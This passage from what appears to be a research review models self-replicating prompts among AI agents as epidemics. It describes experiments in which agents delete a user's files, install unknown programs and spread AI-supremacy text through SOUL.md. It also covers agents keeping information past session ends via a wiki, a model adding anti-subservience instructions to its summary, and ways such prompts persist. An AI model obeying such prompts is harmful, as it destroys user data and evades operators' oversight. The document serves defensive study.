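But reset hosts don't always become susceptible again. In many of the tests in which Papadopoulos and colleagues warned one agent, that agent resisted the text and persuaded the infected agent to remove it from its SOUL.md. One agent that recovered this way left itself a note in the same file describing the tricks the text had used and reminding itself to be sceptical, which gave it something like immunity in later sessions.

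An agent that recognizes the text as a self-replicating prompt but writes nothing down will forget this at the next reset. Resets can therefore help a lineage by erasing resistance, even though they also erase copies. Which effect is larger depends on what the agents save. If they routinely save warnings but not the text itself, each outbreak leaves fewer susceptible hosts for the next one.

Epidemiologists can also calculate how much immunity would stop an outbreak. If a share of hosts is fully immune and everyone mixes at random, R falls by that share, so the outbreak fails once the immune share reaches 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.65, about 39 per cent of agents would need a warning, and at R = 12, about 92 per cent would.

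### Differences between hosts

The simple model also treats all hosts as alike. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put the text into its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Whether the lineage lasts then depends on which hosts meet, even if average susceptibility stays the same. Suppose half of all agents run a model that accepts the text 55 per cent of the time and the other half run one that never does. If each agent has three meetings with partners chosen at random, only half of those partners can accept the text, so R is about 0.83 and the lineage dies out. If agents meet only others that run the same model, perhaps because each company's agents work together, R among the susceptible agents is 1.65 and the lineage can last.

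Wu and colleagues handle such mixtures with a table called a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the number of hosts of one type that a typical infected host of another type infects. A single number calculated from the table, its spectral radius, replaces R. It is the factor by which infections would eventually multiply each generation while clean hosts are plentiful, and the threshold is again 1. A text could therefore survive in a small cluster of susceptible agents while failing almost everywhere else.

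Hosts also differ in how many others they infect. In the simulations of document sharing, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of infections. Some of this difference arose because assistants infected late in a run had little time to infect others. But 43 per cent of those infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the end, also infected nobody.

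Uneven spreading makes a new lineage more likely to die out. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that variation between individuals changes both the chance of an epidemic and its later course, even if R stays the same. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* notes that simulated outbreaks often end early when a few cases do most of the spreading. With R = 1.65, as before, the chance of extinction is 15 per cent if every host has three meetings. If one host in five has fifteen meetings and the rest have none, the average is still three, but the chance of extinction rises to about 86 per cent. This is mainly because the first host has an 80 per cent chance of meeting nobody. The few lineages that survive grow faster at first, because their early hosts include some well-connected ones.

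### When one operator controls every host

The comparison with viruses is weakest where many hosts have the same owner. In the SIS model, hosts recover at different times, as people with measles do, but an operator can wipe all its agents at once.

Suppose hosts keep the text for 24 hours on average and R is 12. If they lose it independently, the share of hosts carrying the text settles at 92 per cent and could stay there for a very long time. If instead the operator clears every context and every file at midnight, the lineage ends on the first night, no matter how widely it has spread. A formula that uses only the average time until a reset gives the same result for both cases.

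But the wipe has to be nearly complete. In the same example, with b = 0.5 per hour, suppose the operator of 10,000 agents misses one infected agent in a hundred. About 92 infected agents remain, and the text returns to half its former level in about ten hours.

A large population also protects a lineage less when events affect every host at once. *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model* (2021) studies infections in which conditions for the whole population switch at random between more and less favorable to spread. In some such cases, the time to extinction grows only as a power of the population size. If that power were two, ten times as many hosts would make a lineage last about a hundred times as long. With independent resets and R above 1, the time grows exponentially with population size, so in large enough populations it is far longer.

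Hosts can also change together without anyone intending to stop the text. Wu and colleagues mention shared prompts and common model versions as reasons agents may fail at the same time, and the same features could make agents recover together. Retiring a model can also have this effect if its replacement rejects the text. *Persona Parasitology* lists human control of training, model behaviour and platforms among the ways AI differs from the environments of biological parasites.

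This control rarely extends beyond one company's systems. After an operator clears the text from its agents, they can pick it up again from another operator's agents, much as travellers can bring measles back to a small town where it had died out.

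## Tests on agents whose context is wiped between meetings

A lineage can outlast context resets only if infected agents can still infect others after a reset. It will also die out if the text becomes less infectious with every hop. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested for both problems in experiments they call the virus chain. Two agents exchange messages, the software wipes the context, and the second agent, now infected, meets a third. Any text that reaches the third agent must have come through the second agent's files.

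### How the virus chain works

Each agent has its own sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where it can run commands and edit files. At the start of a session, the software tells the agent that it is connected to another agent and prompts it to continue its task or find one. The two agents then take ten turns each. They can communicate only by message and are free to ignore each other.

The first agent's SOUL.md, the file that goes into its system prompt, contains only the self-replicating prompt. Its partner has OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md, which includes an instruction to be careful with the user's data. The researchers chose the standard file because most real agents probably run with something similar, and because it is harder for a prompt to overcome than a blank file.

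After the last turn, a language model judges from the partner's files whether the partner is likely to spread the text after the wipe. For prompts that ask for an action, the researchers separately record whether the agent carried it out.

One round of these meetings is a hop. Ideally, every newly infected agent would meet several new ones, but the number of meetings would soon become unmanageable. If each infected agent met ten others and infected half of them, the tenth hop alone would take almost 20 million meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the newly infected agents. With ten meetings per hop, for example, five newly infected agents would get two partners each.

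The researchers dropped every agent that the self-replicating prompt had not infected, because they wanted to measure how often an infected agent infects a new one.

This procedure makes it easy for a lineage to survive, because the fewer agents catch the text, the more partners each one gets at the next hop. With 20 meetings per hop, the usual number in the researchers' five-hop checks, a text that infected only one agent in five would still have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting ten hops. In a real network, agents wouldn't meet more partners just because the text had become less persuasive. The share of meetings that led to an infection at each hop is therefore much more informative than whether the text reached the tenth hop.

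The way the meetings were set up also made it easier for the text to spread. The software connected every infected agent to a clean one, and both usually started with almost nothing to do. If an agent stopped acting, it received an automatic request to continue. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this setup pushed the agents to interact, and that real-world agents might talk to each other much less.

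### Prompts that ask for an action

Four of the prompts asked agents to do something on their computers. One asked them to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, another to secretly change a programming tool so that it marked the user's code files, a third to delete a user's files, and the fourth to install a program from an unknown source. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents.

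The infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. The first agent infected 61 per cent of its partners, and later agents with the text in their SOUL.md infected 55 per cent. All four prompts also lasted through a separate test of 20 hops. If a text had lost a tenth of its infectiousness at each hop, the rate would have halved in about seven hops.

The slight fall came from agents not passing the prompt on, which happened in 1 per cent of the first agent's meetings but 23 per cent of later agents' meetings. The first agent's SOUL.md had contained only the prompt, whereas later agents often added it to the standard text, which gave them other things to attend to. When later agents did pass the prompt on, about 71 per cent of their partners caught it, compared with 62 per cent of the first agent's partners, so there is no sign here that it became less persuasive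 as it spread.

The rates stayed level largely because the prompts asked for exact copying and most agents complied. The researchers had bred these prompts over many generations and kept only those that survived a five-hop check, so the result shows that such prompts exist but not that they are common. A fifth prompt, meant to make agents leak secrets, never spread among Haiku agents despite several attempts. The published error bars understate the uncertainty at later hops because the researchers calculated them as if the result of the previous hop were fixed.

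These rates measure only one of the three quantities that determine the reproduction number, R, which is the chance that a meeting passes the text on. The tests couldn't measure how often agents would meet, because the researchers decided that, or how long a host would keep the text, because each host had only one session in which to spread it. An agent that didn't mention the text in that session might have done so in the next.

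Each new partner in the chain is also uninfected, so every hop resembles the first days of an epidemic. The experiment can't show what share of a population would end up infected, or whether the text would still be there a month later.

### Ideologies that kept spreading as their content changed

The other prompts carried an ideology. Two were benign, a love of whales and a concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other four advocated AI supremacy or the dominance of China, Germany or the United States. Texts bred without wipes gave mixed results, so the researchers bred new ones on two-hop chains. They used Haiku for the benign ideologies and Gemini 3 Flash for the other four, none of which spread among Haiku agents.

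In the ten-hop runs, the researchers measured spread and content separately. An agent stayed in the chain if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original ideology had disappeared. To measure the ideology, they asked infected agents questions that might bring it out. For the AI welfare text, for example, they asked for advice on shutting down a group of outdated AI agents. A language model then scored the answers from 0, for no trace of the ideology, to 2, for a clear expression of it.

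Some texts kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. Others gradually lost it but still infected new agents about as often as before. A text about American dominance turned into a technical note about the agents' dependence on a certain type of processor and operating system. The AI welfare text lost its position on AI rights, leaving a custom in which each agent treated the next as a real mind and asked it to do the same. The AI supremacy text began as a claim that artificial minds were superior at making decisions and ended as a plan to maintain a set of rules until humans gave the agents something to do.

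Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite their standard SOUL.md, so the new text blended with the file's instructions to be helpful. Agents also retold the message in their own words as they passed it on, usually making it shorter and more acceptable to themselves. Resets contribute to the blending because they force the text into a file that already contains other instructions, but the retelling would happen without resets.

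Encouragement to spread was the trait these lineages passed on most reliably. This is partly a result of the design, because the researchers removed any agent whose files no longer encouraged spreading but kept agents that had lost the ideology. A natural population would work in a similar way, since a branch ends if it stops spreading but can continue if its message changes. The lineages did survive repeated wipes, but anyone who released such a text to promote an ideology might find that after ten hops it was promoting something else.

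Explicit requests for exact copying reduced the drift. When given a long text with such a request, Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md. Haiku was more reluctant and tended to pass the ideology on through additional files. Even so, many texts that did well over two hops lost their ideology over longer chains. The researchers expect that preserving it would be even harder among agents that run different models and have more varied conversations.

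### Small models that copied their own answers

Text can also change in a consistent direction without any selection, as it did when Stenzel and colleagues at LMU Munich fed small models their own answers. Their program in effect wiped the context at every step, passing on only the latest answer, cut off at 1,000 tokens.

The researchers counted a text as self-replicating only if it recurred at least four times at regular intervals. In the examples they printed, the two smallest models, Qwen and TinyDolphin, started from random characters and soon settled into polite offers of help. The same thing happened when both models worked on a shared pool of five texts. Their answers became nearly identical but continued to differ by about two characters, because TinyDolphin always put a space at the start, while Qwen removed the space at the end and added a line break.

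The texts became more alike because these models tend to write such things, not because offers of help persuaded more hosts. The ideologies in the virus chain may also have become milder because Haiku and Gemini turn most texts into milder ones, or they may have become milder because the milder versions infected more agents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the virus chain with one in which every version gets the same number of successors, whether or not it persuades anyone.

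Stenzel and colleagues tested how accurately models copy a text, but not whether a text can get an agent to save it or send it to someone else. Their models had no files, tools or other work, and couldn't stop the program from using their answers as the next input. Their largest model constantly reworded the text, but this may not be typical of larger models. That model had only seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and in the virus chain, Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash often copied long texts exactly when the texts included instructions to do so.

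### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had proved immune to the action prompts, so Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed new ones specifically for it. They gave it a blank SOUL.md, which makes other models easier to infect, but still failed, even with prompts for harmless actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was blank.

Both models objected to self-replication itself. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent granted that the text it had received might be harmless, but refused to add it to its SOUL.md because spreading such instructions automatically would be unsafe whatever they contained. Haiku was more concerned with whether a request seemed harmful. It rejected the AI supremacy prompt, but accepted the prompt to delete files when the text described this as tidying up a shared computer. In one test, a Haiku agent deleted a user's research notes,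 budget and login details from its sandbox, then saved the instructions for the next agent.

More capable models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku. All these models predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the results don't show a trend clear enough to predict how newer models would behave. Most of the comparisons also used prompts bred for Haiku or Gemini 3 Flash, so a low infection rate on another model could mean that the model is resistant or that nobody has yet bred a prompt for it. Resistance is the more likely explanation for Sonnet, because the researchers tried to breed prompts for it.

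### Tasks, identity files and trust

Agents with a blank SOUL.md were the easiest to infect, but giving an agent a personality did not always protect it. One agent with a pirate personality installed the program from the unknown source, saved the whole prompt and promised, in pirate language, to pass it on.

Agents with coding tasks spread the prompt less, mainly because the work distracted them. An infected agent would often start a session, find the files of an unfinished project and forget about the prompt. One decided to preserve the cryptocurrency advertisement, but then asked its partner only about the next step in a book-tracking app. In this experiment, if an agent forgot the prompt once, that branch of the lineage ended. In ordinary use, the prompt would still be in the agent's SOUL.md at the next session, so work might slow the spread without stopping it.

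In another variation, the software told agents they had joined a social network for agents and were talking to other members. The messages still arrived directly, but infection rates dropped considerably. One agent pointed out that it could not verify its partner's identity and refused to save instructions from an agent it had just met.

These results matter because the default test combines several conditions that favor the prompt. The agents have no work to do, they treat the other agent as a legitimate contact, and they can edit a file that becomes part of their own system prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that real agents may not have such a file. Without one, an agent would have to save the prompt somewhere less prominent, and agents that saved it in other files passed it on much less often.

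### A one-paragraph warning

Adding one paragraph to the standard SOUL.md stopped the action prompts completely. The paragraph explained that some agents carry self-replicating ideas or goals, and that a request to do something and pass the request on is a sign of such an idea or goal. The researchers used the first version they generated and did not try to improve it.

They then spent 15 generations trying to breed action prompts that could overcome the warning in Haiku agents. The model that wrote the new versions could read full transcripts of the failures, which showed what the prompts had to get around. It produced more than 150 prompts, and none spread beyond the first hop. Most failed to convince even one agent. In a few cases, an agent carried out the action but refused to pass the prompt on, so the lineage still ended.

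The warning probably works because these prompts depend on explicit instructions to spread them. In the researchers' experience, agents stop spreading a text unless it includes a clear and prominent instruction to do so, and the clearer the instruction, the more easily a warned agent can recognise it. The warning also returns to the context after every reset because it is in the same file that the prompt is meant to occupy.

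A different kind of text might avoid this problem. The researchers mention prompts that trick a model into ignoring its system prompt, and their method was unlikely to find subtle ones. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by using words with no obvious connection to it. The bias then spread through a network of six agents, in two layouts, weakening but not disappearing. A warning about requests to pass something on might not help when there is no such request. But an influence that weakens as it spreads is less likely to sustain a long lineage than a text that agents copy exactly.

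The researchers gave the warning to every new agent in the chain, so the test also doesn't show what would happen in a network where only some agents had it.

### A failed second hop on a simulated social network

In the virus chain, an infected agent sends its text directly to one other agent, but on a social network the text competes with everything else members post. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues built Clawstagram, a local imitation of Moltbook. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents on which tens of thousands of agents interacted at its peak. The researchers first let six agents fill Clawstagram with posts and comments.

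Each hop had two parts. In the first part, a clean agent browsed the network, where the newest post contained the self-replicating prompt, and had to save the prompt in its files. The software then wiped the agent's context and moved the network forward two hours, adding new posts. In the second part, the agent returned and had to write a post that would spread the prompt. This post became the starting point for the next agent.

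The researchers bred action prompts for this setting with two search methods, using Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. They found some that infected a first agent, although this was difficult. They found none that infected a second, even when the agents had a blank SOUL.md and the action was harmless.

The chain broke because the infected agents wrote poor copies. Clawstagram was full of posts about consciousness and digital souls, which influenced what the agents wrote. One prompt invited newcomers to join a friendly welcoming custom with a few practical steps, but the agent it infected mentioned the steps only in passing and wrote a long reflection on what it means to welcome someone. Even carefully bred posts rarely infected anyone, so poor copies had almost no chance.

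On a real social network, thousands of agents might read the same post, which helps the prompt spread. If one reader in a hundred were infected, a single post could infect dozens of agents. But if the posts those agents write infect nobody, the prompt stops after one hop, however many agents read the first post.

Some features of the simulation may have made spreading harder than it would be on Moltbook. Returning agents often recognised the names of the same few members and may have seen little point in repeating the message to them. The range of topics was also narrow, and every agent had only just joined. But the software helped the prompt spread by ensuring that each new agent came across it. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge that spreading would be harder on the real network.

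The researchers had some success only when ordinary software did part of the copying. In this version, the infected agent's post persuaded other agents to run an installation script, which replaced their SOUL.md with an infected one. About 60 per cent of attempts succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 per cent with GPT-5.4, while Haiku resisted. Because the script installed an exact copy, each new host would start with the same instructions as the last, however badly it later paraphrased them. The researchers expected this to work over several hops but tested only one.

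## Where a prompt can survive between contexts

In the virus chain, a prompt survived each reset in files on the agent's own computer. A prompt can also persist in an email, on a web page or in a person's notes. These places differ in how long and how accurately they keep a text, and in how likely a model is to read it again.

The table shows how common carriers usually work. Products differ, and operators can change many of these settings.

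| Carrier | How long the text lasts | Read back automatically? | How exactly it is kept | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier conversation | Until the next summary or the end of the session | Yes, at every turn | Reworded and shortened | The application, or the user by ending the session |
| Memory file | Until someone overwrites or deletes it | In some products; in others the agent must open it | Exactly as the agent wrote it, often in its own words | The agent, user or operator |
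| File loaded into the system prompt | Until someone overwrites or deletes it | Yes, at the start of every session | Exactly | The user or operator, and the agent if it can edit the file |
| Searchable memory store | Until deletion, or until newer items push it out | Only when it matches the current topic | Often word for word | The operator, and sometimes the user |
| Shared documents and messages | Often months or years | Messages often; documents when someone uses them | Exactly, unless an agent rewrites them | Each person who holds a copy, and administrators |
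| Public web posts | Until removal, with copies possibly remaining elsewhere | No, an agent has to find them | Exactly | The author, moderators or site owner |
| People who copy and paste | As long as they keep the text and stay interested | No | Exactly if pasted, loosely if retold | The person |
| Training data | As long as developers use the data or models trained on it | Not as text, but it influences every answer | Mostly as tendencies, occasionally word for word | The developer, who must also retrain the model |

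### Writing, re-reading and acting

A stored copy can't lead to another copy until something brings it back into a model's context. Re-entry is the moment when this happens. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe how prompts spread through files as three events in a fixed order. In simplified notation:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

A file carries a prompt from one context to another only if three things happen in this order. First, an agent writes text from an outsider into the file. Then the software loads the file into a model's context. Finally, the model, influenced by the text, takes an action that could spread the text or do harm.

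A program can read a file without adding its words to a model's context. A format checker may read a file only to report whether the format is valid, and a backup program reads it only to copy it. A prompt on a backup disk therefore won't re-enter a context unless someone restores the files and an agent opens them.

The action also has to copy the prompt, which not every high-risk action does. Zha and Wang's list of such actions includes running programs and changing permissions as well as sending messages. A prompt that only makes an agent delete files does damage without replicating.

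Zha and Wang tested the sequence on three open-source frameworks for running agents. In each framework, a single message led to a chain of three infected agents, and another chain of three crossed from one framework to another. The infection spread without human action after the first message, because the software regularly started the agents to check for work and loaded the infected file each time. The chains were too short to show whether a lineage would last, and the two models the paper names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by the standards of late 2026.

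In one framework, the researchers also switched off the agents' permissions. Without permission to send messages, an infected agent kept the prompt but couldn't infect others. Without permission to write files, it could infect others but lost the prompt at the next reset. A lineage could still survive without file writing if each host passed the prompt on before its reset, as in the earlier example of two agents that infect each other in turn.

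Software can therefore block re-entry instead of preventing every suspicious write. Zha and Wang propose that it track which files contain outside text, or anything an agent wrote after reading outside text, and refuse to load those files while the agent can do anything risky. They prove that no prompt can complete the sequence if the software detects every time an agent reads outside text, labels every such file, and restricts what agents can do after reading outside text directly. In their tests on one framework, the defence stopped every attack they had demonstrated.

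Useful notes often contain outside text too. If an agent reads a web page and saves what it learned, this rule makes the file suspect. Zha and Wang's defence allows some of this material into trusted memory after checking its form and content. They report that the agents' normal work continued, but give no figures for how often the defence blocked something harmless.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent not to change its own files. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent emails to an OpenClaw agent to try to make it leak a secret. The agent had instructions never to reveal secrets or change its own files because of anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had got the secret. This is encouraging, but the challenge was about leaks, so we can't tell from it how often text from an email could have got into the agent's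 files.

### Summaries and saved reasoning

A summary is an unusual carrier because it always goes straight into the shortened context. Whether a prompt survives therefore depends on what the summary keeps.

Willison quotes an example that OpenAI published in September 2026. A model in training summarised its work on a programming task and added instructions of its own, including one to feel no obligation to be subservient to the user. After the summary replaced the original text, the model continued the task without mentioning the instructions, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour. The instructions got through one summary, but a later one left them out without anyone trying to remove them. OpenAI saw such cases extremely rarely, and this one was not a prompt replicator because the added text contained no instruction to copy itself.

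If each summary had an 80 per cent chance of keeping a particular instruction, the instruction would have only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten successive summaries. Zha and Wang found that an attacker can improve these odds. When they ran prompts through simulated summarising and paraphrasing, the prompts they had optimised to survive it more often kept the instructions to save and spread the prompt. The exact wording was still vulnerable to change. They do not publish the rates.

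A less obvious carrier is a model's saved reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send applications an encrypted record of how a model reached its answer, which the applications can return later. In August 2026, Willison described a paper in which researchers replayed these records in other sessions, for other users and into other models. Models seemed much more likely to follow instructions in these records, apparently because they treated them as their own reasoning. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies about them.

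### Files and memory stores

Memory files usually last much longer than summaries, since they stay on disk until someone changes them. But the agent often chooses the wording, so the file may hold a paraphrase of the prompt from the start. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues used an agent's long-term memory to carry a prompt between contexts.

The attacks in *AgentWorm* relied on configuration files that OpenClaw agents read at startup. These files are relatively easy to protect, because most agents rarely need to change them. Zha and Wang's defence seals the files, so an agent that has read malicious text can't overwrite them.

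A searchable memory store often keeps the original text word for word, which preserves a prompt better than a summary does. The software typically converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current question, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A prompt about whales may therefore go months without being retrieved if the agent's owner only asks about invoices. To re-enter the context often, the text has to resemble things people frequently ask about.

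Selection can act on this because two prompts that are equally persuasive once a model reads them could still differ in how often a search finds them. A prompt could gain by turning up in many searches, but lose if it is so irrelevant that the agent ignores it.

A full store may drop its oldest items, as the agents' memories did in the simulations by Gu and colleagues. If the agent saves another copy each time it reads the prompt, the latest copy becomes the newest item in the store. Otherwise, the prompt stays only until the agent has saved enough other material to push it out.

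### Documents, messages and web posts

An agent's operator often cannot control the documents and messages that hold a prompt. A person who sends an infected email can remove it from their own mailbox, but the recipient still has a copy. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, shared documents carried the prompt.

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that a prompt could persist in Word documents and spread through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. When someone uses an infected document as source material, Copilot may copy its hidden instructions into the new document. If another person later uses that second document as a source, the instructions can spread again. Willison notes that the first document needn't be present by then, so deleting it would not stop the spread. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that the technique still worked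 144 days after Måløy told Microsoft about it.

How often a prompt in a document re-enters a context depends on ordinary office habits. If someone starts each monthly report from the previous one, a prompt in the report has about twelve chances a year to re-enter one. A prompt in an archived contract may have none, although the archive may keep the contract much longer.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied self-replicating prompts into several carriers of this kind: emails, files, code comments and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. GPT-Red is a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that they can learn to resist. It found the first such prompts in June 2026, and OpenAI published the result on 25 September.

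Each published example showed one agent making a copy in a simulation. None showed a second agent reading that copy and making another, so the examples are evidence that an agent can copy the prompt, but not that the copies can produce further copies. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, adds that OpenAI had seen no sign of these prompts in real incidents and now uses self-copying as one of the attacks in training new models.

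Public web posts can reach agents that have no other connection with one another, and they can be hard to remove for good. SiliconANGLE reported that AI agents began writing to a public wiki in May 2026. Some of the pages let the agents work out when their sessions were about to end. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the pages, and backup pages then appeared. The posts don't seem to have been self-replicating prompts, but they show that agents can use a public site to keep information after a session ends.

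A post also has to compete with other pages to be read. An agent usually finds a page through a search or while browsing the site. A prompt that nobody links to or searches for could stay online for ten years without re-entering a context. Even if an agent reads and saves the post, the lineage still needs a usable copy from that agent, the step that failed on the simulated social network.

### People and training data

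People can carry a prompt between systems that have no technical connection. Someone who likes a chatbot's answer can paste it into another company's chatbot, post it on a forum, or keep it for a year and try it again, as some users have done with personas they grew attached to. Pasting preserves every word, including parts the person never read closely, while retelling usually keeps only what the person found interesting.

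A prompt that depends on people to copy it must give them a reason to do so and then get a model to act on it. People also notice things that software would copy automatically. A user may delete a strange line about passing the message on, which would remove the part that made the text replicate.

Training data is the only carrier in the table that puts its effects into a model's weights. Clearing the context doesn't undo these effects, and every instance of the model has them. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch with different amounts of text about aligned or misaligned AI. They found that discussion of AI in the training data contributed to misaligned behaviour.

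That is good evidence that writing about AI can affect later models, but much weaker evidence that a particular prompt can reproduce this way. The researchers varied the amount of a whole type of text, and one web page would make up a tiny share of a large model's training data. Even if a model absorbed an attitude from the page, the lineage would continue only if the model also wrote something similar that ended up in another model's training data.

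Agents sometimes mention training data as a way for a prompt to survive. In the coding experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent infected with the AI welfare text told another that the idea would remain in future training data even if they were both erased. An agent can write this without knowing what a developer will collect. But if such conversations ended up on public websites, a developer might collect them unintentionally, and removing their influence after training would be much harder than deleting a file.

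Exact copies are possible too, because models can memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. A model could therefore reproduce a widely copied prompt word for word, but only if a user asked something that brought it out. For most texts, training would preserve at most a tendency to write in a certain way.

### Where the text returns in the context

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the best figures on how much the carrier matters. In the virus chain, 88 per cent of the agents infected with prompts that asked for an action had saved the prompt in SOUL.md, and so in their system prompt. Agents with the prompt in SOUL.md infected their next partner in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with only 17 per cent for those that had saved it elsewhere.

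Most of the difference in infection rates came from agents that didn't try to pass the prompt on. Agents that had saved it in other files made no attempt in 68 per cent of meetings, and in another 14 per cent the partner didn't accept it. For agents with the prompt in SOUL.md, the figures were 23 and 22 per cent. If the agents with other files had tried as often as those with SOUL.md, and had still persuaded the same share of the partners they tried to infect, they would have infected about 40 per cent of all partners.

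The agents could see the files. In a published transcript, both agents start their session by reading the memory file and SOUL.md and then listing the other files. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that found the prompt outside the system prompt often overlooked or dismissed its instructions to spread it. Unlike text in the system prompt, which is part of the agent's own instructions, text in another file may look like something left over from earlier work.

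The agents chose where to save the prompt, however, so the location may not explain the whole difference. A half-convinced agent might have saved a weaker version of the text in a separate file, and it might have infected fewer partners even if the software had moved that file into the system prompt. The result also applies only to action prompts, because Haiku agents usually kept ideologies in other files and still spread them.

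The gap might matter less over several sessions. If an agent with the prompt in an ordinary file had the same 17 per cent chance in every session, it would be more likely to have spread the prompt after five sessions than an agent with the prompt in SOUL.md would be after one. This probably overestimates the spread, because an agent that has ignored a file once may well ignore it again.

Zha and Wang compared two groups of files that the software loads into different parts of the context. They found that agents obeyed malicious text more often when the software loaded it into the user prompt, where a user's requests normally appear. This seems to contradict what Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded about the system prompt, but both results could be correct, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the software loads with files that the agent has to open. Loading a file automatically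 may help a prompt a great deal, and loading it as a request may help even more than loading it as background.

Zha and Wang also measured a different outcome. They recorded whether an agent obeyed the text, not whether the prompt spread to the next agent. An agent could obey by deleting a file without passing the prompt on. Their paper reports the results only as "High" for the user prompt and "Lower" for the system prompt, so we can't tell how large the gap was.

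They suggest two reasons for it. Training may make models treat the user's turn as a direct command and the system prompt as background, and text near the end of the context, just before the model's answer, may have more influence. The first reason is questionable because developers also train models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with a user's request. A simpler possibility is that the files were different. Those loaded into the user prompt included task lists, while those in the system prompt described the agent's identity or policies. A model might be more likely to act on a line in a to-do list wherever the list appears.

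Willison discusses research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that fits this suggestion. They found that the style of a text can influence models more than the markers that show whether it came from the developer, the user or the model itself. If so, a carrier's official position in the context may matter less than how its contents are written.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly placing the same prompt in a SOUL.md file, a list of scheduled tasks or an ordinary file, and then counting how many new agents each host infects. If scheduled tasks are the most effective, there will be many places to protect. Of the 31 carriers that Zha and Wang identified in the three frameworks, 26 feed into the user prompt and only five into the system prompt.

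### How long a carrier must hold the text

A carrier needs to keep a prompt only until the prompt next enters a context. That wait can be long, and how long it can be depends on how many new copies the prompt makes when a model reads it.

Suppose a model reads each stored copy once, after T days. If the copy is still there, it leads to an average of m new stored copies. Suppose also that copies disappear at random, whatever their age, and last L days on average. The chance that a copy survives the wait is then e^(−T/L), and the reproduction number is

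R = m × e^(−T/L)

The lineage can grow only if R is above 1, so T must be less than L × ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. If m is 2 and copies last 30 days on average, T must be below 30 × 0.693, or about 21 days. Random deletion removes half the copies in about that time, and the lineage can lose half without shrinking because each copy that a model reads is replaced by two.

A more infectious prompt can wait longer, but the limit is not proportional to m. With the same 30-day average, the limit is about three days if m is 1.1, 15 days if m is 1.65, and 75 days if m is 12. A prompt with an m of 12 makes six times as many copies as one with an m of 2, but its limit is less than four times as long.

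A prompt's survival depends on the pattern of deletion as well as the average lifetime of a file. If an operator deletes every file exactly 30 days after its creation, the lineage loses no copies during a 29-day wait but ends if the wait lasts 31 days. Variation in the waiting time helps the prompt, because copies that a model reads early make up for those that are deleted. If waits vary at random in the same way as the lifetimes of the copies, a prompt with an m of 2 can grow as long as the average wait is below 30 days, instead of 21.

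Many carriers bring a text back more than once. Suppose the software loads a file every day until someone deletes it, again after 30 days on average, and each reading leads to n new copies on average. Adding up the chances that the file is still there on day one, day two and so on gives

R = n / (e^(1/30) − 1), or about 29.5 × n

R is then above 1 if n is more than about 0.034, or about one new copy for every 30 readings. In the virus chain, agents with the prompt in an ordinary file infected 17 per cent of their partners, five times this threshold. If an agent met one uninfected partner a day and those odds never changed, even the weaker type of file would be enough to keep R above 1. In practice, the odds would fall as uninfected partners became harder to find or as agents learned to ignore the file. A warning in the system prompt could bring them close to zero, however long the file lasted.

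In the frameworks that Zha and Wang studied, a stored prompt waited mainly for the agent's next scheduled turn. If the software wakes each agent every half hour, and a model reads each copy of a prompt only once and makes an average of 1.1 new copies, the prompt needs files that last a little over five hours on average to keep spreading. Clearing each agent's files once a day, at staggered times, might therefore not stop it.

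Training data is at the other extreme. If a year passes before a developer collects a web page and m is 2, such pages would have to stay online for an average of about 527 days. If the average were 30 days, only about five pages in a million would still be online by then. Once the developer has collected a page, taking it offline doesn't affect the copy in the dataset.

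## How many generations selection needs

A prompt that spreads every half hour through scheduled tasks could go through about 17,500 generations in a year, while a prompt that relies on training data might go through one. Both lineages could survive, but selection could improve the half-hourly one far faster. A better variant gains on its rivals only when hosts infect new hosts, so it gains nothing while it waits in storage. Whether prompts have time to adapt therefore depends on how many generations an improvement needs to spread and how long each generation takes.

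### From one host to all of them

Suppose 1,000 hosts carry a prompt, and one of them holds a variant that spreads slightly better. The selection coefficient, s, is the variant's proportional advantage in reproduction per generation. If s is 0.1, the variant infects 11 new hosts for every 10 that the ordinary version infects from the same number of hosts. For simplicity, assume that the total number of infected hosts, N, stays at 1,000.

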